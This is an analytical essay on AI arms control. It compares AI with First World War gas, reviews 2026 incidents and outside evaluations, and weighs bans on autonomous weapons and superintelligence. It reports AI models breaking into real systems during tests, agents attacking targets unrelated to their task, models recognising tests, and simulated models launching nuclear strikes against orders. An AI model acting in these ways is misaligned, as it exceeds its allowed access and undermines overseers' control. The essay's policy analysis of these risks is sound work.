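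Many people would say that risking human extinction is worse than losing to a rival state. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the Earth's atmosphere. He thought it would be better to live as a slave of the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The Manhattan Project's physicists went ahead after their calculations convinced them that this could not happen, so they did not knowingly accept a substantial risk of extinction.

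The example is simplified in two ways that make building superintelligence look more attractive. It assumes that an American superintelligence would completely remove the danger from China, and it leaves out the chance that China would attack the project before it was finished.

### Gas failed early, but AI may fail late

At Loos, officers could see within hours that the gas had injured their own men. Blowback was a nuisance from the start, and gas did not become more valuable as it became more dangerous to its users.

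AI may become more dangerous as it becomes more useful. Each year of good results gives an army or a company a reason to hand over more work to it, including work that people used to check. If a system can resist correction only once it is very capable, its record before then may look excellent. By the time leaders learned that it was a bad weapon, they might be unable to stop using it.

When gas visibly failed during the First World War, armies found better ways to deliver it instead of giving it up. Early accidents with AI might likewise lead governments to pay for better safeguards and carry on.

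Developers got a warning from the accidents of 2026, but some of the accidents became known only months later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside firm had set up the tests wrongly and connected them to the internet.

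Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered at least seven months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An army would notice right away if it gassed its own trenches, but AI incidents like these can go unnoticed for months.

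Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better security can keep a test off the internet, but it is less clear that better security would contain a much more capable model with the same faults.

### What outside evaluators found

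In August 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of its own risks, including misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways the rating could be wrong. A model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

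METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk had probably been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

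Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but the reviewers say that the company removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they become more valuable, unless control improves as well. A government that funds more capable AI is therefore removing the main protection that the reviewers found. For the same reason, a low risk today is poor evidence that the risk from superintelligence will be low.

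METR had much greater access for a second review, in November, of the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations had seen that evidence but remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

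Competition can keep a government from learning facts that might persuade it to stop competing. A head of state who wants to know how close AI is to improving itself depends on a few companies, and each has a commercial reason to keep the answer secret.

### Calls to slow down

Some people with the best access to that evidence became more worried during 2026. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. On 12 September he asked the whole industry to slow down.

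Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

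He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He wanted to slow development, not halt it, to allow perhaps an extra year or two for alignment research. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

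ABC News reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly promised to admit outside evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry that month and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers thought their companies were trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

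Makers of a product rarely warn that it could get out of control. Coxon and Benton gave up their jobs, while the heads of the companies risked less. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as a way to advertise how powerful AI was. Amodei also thought that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead, the outcome that would make China least willing to join.

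The companies' actions are better evidence of how they see the risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained that Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and had dropped its unilateral promise to slow or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough.

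Amodei answered that much of this was ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. A company that thinks the risk is serious but would still rather race than let others win could have done everything on both lists.

### What governments seem to believe

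A state's choice depends on the risk its leaders perceive, whatever the true risk is. Trump believes the danger is a hoax, so his estimate of *q* is close to zero. With *q* that low, racing is the better choice in the example above even if China has stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the alert channel with China and wrote that the White House accord called for steps similar to his own. The channel and the accord are sensible precautions if a government expects occasional accidents, but very small ones if it expects a substantial chance of catastrophe.

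China's estimate of the risk of losing control is hard to infer from what it says. Its leaders' warnings suggest a higher estimate, but a state that is behind gives up less by being cautious, and an authoritarian government may want controllable AI partly so that it can control what its citizens read. China has also not offered to stop anything.

No official in either country has published a probability. Even a published probability might not be a reliable guide to policy, because the government would also have to decide how much winning was worth.

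### Would informed states stop?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that governments would stop trying to build superintelligence if they understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody is close to being able to make a superintelligence serve its makers, and that building one would kill everyone, including the leaders who ordered it. They expect that leaders who believed this would want a treaty and would help enforce it. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because it knows that nobody would win a nuclear war.

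They concede that some government might race if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, which fits the threshold of about 8% in the example above. But they think these odds are far too optimistic. If catastrophe is nearly certain, the superintelligence race is, in their words, "a race to suicide", and no gain is large enough to justify building the AI.

Few people would dispute that leaders would stop developing superintelligence if they were certain it would kill them, but they may never be certain. Experts disagree about how difficult superintelligence would be to control, and leaders who want to continue can find advisers who think the risk is small. METR's judgement that the 2026 models posed little risk would also make a warning of near-certain death harder to believe, even though the two are compatible.

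Amodei rejects the assumption that the odds are so bad. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In November, he wrote that it is wrong to think of building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because careful training, better tools for looking inside models, and developers willing to hold a model back could make the risk very small. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

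If he is right, *q* depends on how states build AI, and a careful project might bring it below the threshold. He also wants limits on the pace of development, because a race leaves less time for careful work. His reply weakens the case for a permanent ban more than the case for an agreement to slow down. It does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares if they are right that no amount of care would be enough with present methods.

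The North Korean example is also less reassuring than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it could benefit from having them without firing them. They think building a superintelligence would itself be fatal, but a leader who expected to keep one safely contained would want it for the same reason North Korea wanted nuclear weapons.

Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence do not rely on persuasion alone, because one unconvinced government could be enough to cause the disaster they fear. They want the major powers to warn that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and would use force if necessary. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such a coalition might deter a small country, but the countries most likely to build superintelligence are the United States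 and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so attacking either would be far more dangerous than the strike on Iran. A ban would therefore require convincing both governments.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest a way to prepare before that happens. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They rate that risk as high if the US government races or if private companies remain lightly regulated, as they are now. They rate it as medium if states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and low only under an international halt.

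Those ratings are their own judgements, and they admit that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and might have to last for decades. But they think even people who doubt the need for a halt should want governments to be able to impose one. States could build the necessary monitoring and legal powers now and decide later whether to use them.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or trying harder to manipulate its tests. If the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before the danger arrived. They would need to agree now on what would change their minds, even if they still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is.

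Her proposal would give AI something like the early, visible failures that gas had, but it depends on being able to recognize the warning signs. In November METR published an assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

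## Prohibiting particular uses of AI while general AI continues

States that gave up chemical weapons kept their chemical industries. Companies still make phosgene, one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, because it is used to make common plastics. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must report it and may have to admit inspectors, but it can still sell it. Older treaties worked in much the same way. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states signed agreements on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships between 1868 and 1936, and that none was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

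If states treat AI like this, they will keep the general technology and renounce some of its uses. Governments would probably find it easiest to give up uses that add little to their military strength and uses that frighten their own commanders, such as deploying a machine that could start a war without orders. They would probably refuse to give up a use that wins battles, however many other countries object. This prediction would be wrong if a major power renounced a military use of AI that it valued and could control.

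| Case | What states gave up | Who agreed | How anyone could check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | No known way | Almost none at the time |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Letting AI take "major military actions" on its own | The United States and China, by the American account | Neither side has said | Small |
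| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nothing so far | No agreement on limits | Not settled | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Certain civilian practices, such as social scoring | The European Union, for companies and public bodies | Regulators with power to demand documents and fine | Some lost business and police powers; none for armed forces |

### Nuclear use and "major military actions"

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this a big victory for Biden because China had reportedly resisted nuclear talks for months. The agreement required nothing new of the United States, which had already endorsed human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. A month before Lima, the Biden administration had also barred the use of AI to get round launch procedures.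 China's concession was to declare the rule in public. According to The Edge Singapore, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the agreement was not prompted by concern that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI.

Neither country can check on the other, because an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control, as Lamberth and Scharre point out. The statement also covers only the final decision. AI could still sort the radar and satellite data that reach a president, and a president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning might have little left to decide. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American plan to connect the armed forces' sensors and commanders, with AI doing much of the analysis. The plan includes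 connecting nuclear command and communications.

Commanders have their own reasons to want a person in charge. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These models are old by now, and simulations differ from real crises. Still, officers would avoid a weapon that might fire against orders even without a treaty, so the rule requires something that both armed forces already want.

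Two years after Lima, Donald Trump and Xi seem to have extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent described the result on television the day after their Shenzhen meeting, and his wording, as quoted by AsiaOne, shifted as he spoke. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without involving a human.

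The first of these three rules would bar a drone from choosing its own target. Under the other two, a general could order an offensive and let machines choose every target, because a person would have launched the operation. The narrower reading is more likely, because Bessent used it twice and the Pentagon is paying for drone swarms. No Chinese text has confirmed any of the three. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

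On the narrower reading, the understanding requires little of American forces. In June 2026 Trump had signed a directive to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the systems must also be "steerable" and "controllable". A government that already wants to control its weapons can promise a rival to do so. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, which is probably why they could reach it.

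### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human oversight are harder to prohibit, because some armies expect them to win battles. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to start that year, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 governments favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

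*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the draft used the term "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain. By about two on Saturday morning, this had become an "instrument" that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the draft no longer included the prohibitions and only required states to "elaborate" an instrument, which might or might not be binding. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies described the same outcome.

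So the states that build such weapons gave up nothing. The majority could now write a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines and cluster munitions did, but the leading producers would probably stay out of that treaty too.

The narrower proposals fit the prediction well. In a 2018 position paper for the talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that the term covered only systems that nobody could stop once started and that could keep changing their own behaviour, which no competent general would order. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, which armies could accept. It also proposes banning those that target people, and armies would have to give up much more to comply with that.

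The war in Ukraine makes a ban on autonomous attack drones less likely, because jamming gives armies a reason to want them. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, and the enemy jams the signal, often in the last stretch before the target. If software on board can recognise the target and finish the attack, jamming the signal no longer protects the target. As an invented example, if two in ten piloted drones get through heavy jamming and six in ten would do so if they could finish the attack alone, the same number of drones would produce three times as many hits. An army short of pilots also gains if one person can launch several drones and leave them to attack on their own.

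Gas masks made gas less useful, but jamming makes autonomous drones more useful. Jamming disrupts remote control, so the better it gets, the more an army gains from drones that can operate without a pilot. Guns, nets and interceptor drones don't create this incentive because they threaten piloted and autonomous drones alike.

Instead of using an autonomous drone, a person can fly one all the way to the target through an optical fibre cable. But the cable limits the drone's range, and each pilot can fly only one at a time. As long as fibre drones carry out most attacks, autonomous attack offers a modest advantage over them, and an army could do without it. That might change quickly if the front moved or the targets were farther away.

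In 2016, Watts doubted a ban because it was uncertain how effective autonomous weapons would be. The war in Ukraine is removing that uncertainty by showing that they work, which makes restraint harder. There is still a little time left for an early ban like the one that stopped blinding lasers. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have used drones that strike independently in some instances, but not widely. The diplomats have given themselves until 2028, and by then several armies may depend on such drones.

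### Writing a ban around a purpose

Any treaty on AI weapons also has to define what it forbids. The blinding-laser protocol sets no limit on power or wavelength because its drafters did not know how lasers would develop. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. A laser designed to measure distance remains lawful even if it is strong enough to blind.

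The last part of that wording closes a gap in the Hague declaration of 1899. The declaration also defined what it banned by purpose, but it covered only projectiles whose *sole* object was to spread gas, so it arguably did not cover a shell that also scattered shrapnel.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules cover the quantity of a chemical as well as its purpose, which gives inspectors something to measure. If a waterworks held a hundred times the chlorine it could use to treat water, its operator would have to explain the excess.

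The design of a general AI model doesn't reveal whether it will be used as a weapon, because its developers did not build it for a specific purpose. The same model can plan a delivery route or choose the order in which drones attack, depending on its instructions, the surrounding software and any machine it controls. Defence contractors already sell programs that assign tasks to drones and propose targets, and Fujimoto and Benz expect them to add frontier models through their partnerships with AI companies. Banning only models "specifically designed" to select human targets would miss nearly all of these systems, but extending the ban to every model that could select targets would cover most of the industry.

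A ban on the use itself would be clear enough, but a rival would struggle to verify it. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that other experts would all accept. Even if an inspector could confirm that a drone's software waits for a human order, its owner could install a different version later that day.

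Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways round this, each with a price:

- States could limit what outsiders can see. They might ban all small armed drones, whether or not the software is clever, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads.
- They could regulate behaviour, for example how an uncrewed warship acts when it comes close to other ships.
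- They could install devices that report every change to a weapon's software. An innocent update on the eve of a crisis might then look like cheating.
- They could control the computing hardware.

Because of the war in Ukraine, armies would give up much more under the first of these proposals now than when it was made in 2023. To get rid of autonomous drones this way, an army would also have to give up piloted drones, which are among its most effective weapons. The second proposal is more likely to succeed, since collisions at sea help nobody, but it would leave most uses of AI in combat unrestricted.

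A ban based on purpose can work within a single jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids certain practices but leaves the underlying models lawful. Companies and public bodies may not score citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, or, except for medical or safety reasons, use AI to read the emotions of employees and pupils. Regulators can demand documents, employees and customers can complain, and a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No international inspector has comparable powers over the US or Chinese armed forces.

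The list took a market away from firms that sold emotion-reading software to employers, but it is weaker where governments themselves want the technology. Police may still use live facial recognition in public places to look for a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or find a suspect in a serious crime, if national law allows it. The act does not apply at all to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

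That exemption fits the prediction, but it also has a legal explanation. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the drafters might have had to exempt armies even if generals had no interest in AI.

### Prohibiting only superintelligence

Some advocates of restraint would instead prohibit only the most capable AI systems, which do not exist yet, and let states keep most uses of AI, including military ones. Katzke and Futerman think this is practical for two reasons. First, states could distinguish a project to build superintelligence from other AI work, so they could tell whether a rival was cheating. Second, superintelligence is not yet part of the economy, so states could give it up without shutting down anything people rely on.

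A full draft treaty shows what this might require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely.

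The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

To enforce this, states would find existing AI chips through intelligence, supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years, so a hidden cluster of that size could do only limited training.

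Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing needed for one standard test of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate held for today's models, in three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 16 times as much. The draft therefore restricts research as well, and inspectors would rely on interviews and informants to enforce those restrictions.

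Scher and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of their draft agreement more frankly than is usual in such proposals. They concede that it would forgo useful AI abilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. They think a race would be worse, but say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

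It would also prohibit much more than superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B each took about 4–5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and neither is close to superintelligent. People could keep using both, but no company could train another model at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training would produce something dangerous, and a limit that was too high could be fatal. States could negotiate a higher one, but any limit with a safety margin will rule out some models that companies want to build and sell. A government that wants AI for economic growth would therefore lose more than the phrase "ban on superintelligence" suggests.

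The data centres used to train frontier AI in 2026 are hard to hide, because training takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But the companies that might build superintelligence train their commercial models in the same data centres, with the same staff and much the same methods. A state could not identify one site as the superintelligence project and another as ordinary business, in the way that an inspector can tell a sarin plant from a fertiliser plant.

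AI that does research makes permitted and prohibited uses even harder to tell apart. The draft starts by separating training from inference, which is running an existing model. Most inference serves customers and would stay legal. But a thousand copies of a model searching for better training methods are also doing inference, and their chips may look the same as if the copies were writing advertisements. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which is what companies and armies would least want to show them. Scher and colleagues wrote that their proposal was technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but warned that new abilities or methods could undermine it. Over the following year, AI did a growing share of AI research.

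Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence is not built into the economy, since nobody relies on it, but their claim holds less well for the development leading to it. Investors have paid for data centres partly because they expect each generation of models to be better than the last, and a halt would eliminate much of the income they expect even if every existing model kept running. When states agreed to ban nerve agents, no comparable sum of money depended on improving them.

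Delay changes this bargain because the models that states would keep become more useful and more dangerous every year. A halt in late 2026 would leave an economy with far more useful models than a halt in 2023 would have. But a halt today would also keep models in use that can break into a hardened company network for a few hundred dollars.

A ban would have to include nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. A promise about nuclear launches has to include only the nuclear-armed states, each of which has its own reasons to keep it.

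### Whether small bans lead to larger ones

The two agreements the United States and China have reached on military AI require them to give up very little. Lamberth and Scharre would not dismiss them for that. They recommend starting with "low hanging fruit", such as rules for encounters between uncrewed ships modeled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, because arms control tends to build on earlier arms control. They count more than 15 meetings of the leading military powers on arms control between 1868 and 1938, most of which achieved little.

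The US–Chinese record provides some evidence for this. The Lima statement covered one decision about one kind of weapon. It survived a change of American president, and within two years the two countries had apparently applied the idea to military operations in general. Trump rejects most international rules on AI, so he had no obvious reason to continue Biden's work unless he found it useful.

But the rule was extended only to areas where states still gave up little by accepting it. At the Geneva talks, which ended in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the American delegation helped to weaken a text on weapons that its armed forces want. The laser protocol belongs to the same convention, but it did not make a protocol on autonomous weapons any easier to reach. If habits of restraint carried over readily from one weapon to the next, we would expect to see it within a single convention.

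Promises that require little of states may even do some harm if leaders use them as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Bessent listed the Shenzhen understanding among the main achievements of the trip, although it has no published text.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, hope that fear will lead to agreements on military AI, as they think it did for nuclear and biological weapons. They admit that neither Washington nor Beijing will slow down, because each worries that restraint would help the other. Their biological example is weak because the United States had little use for such weapons anyway. Their nuclear example is better, but countries kept nuclear arsenals despite the fear.

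A small agreement seems more likely to lead to larger ones if it requires officials to do something. Under a rule on incidents at sea, navies would have to report near-collisions and discuss them, and each side would learn whether the other's reports were honest. The promises made in Lima and Shenzhen require no reports, so neither government would learn anything about the other even from years of perfect compliance. The promises could begin to matter if the forbidden use became valuable, for instance if attacks became so fast that waiting for a human decision meant losing the first exchange. Each government would then have to give up a valuable capability without being able to see whether its rival was doing the same.
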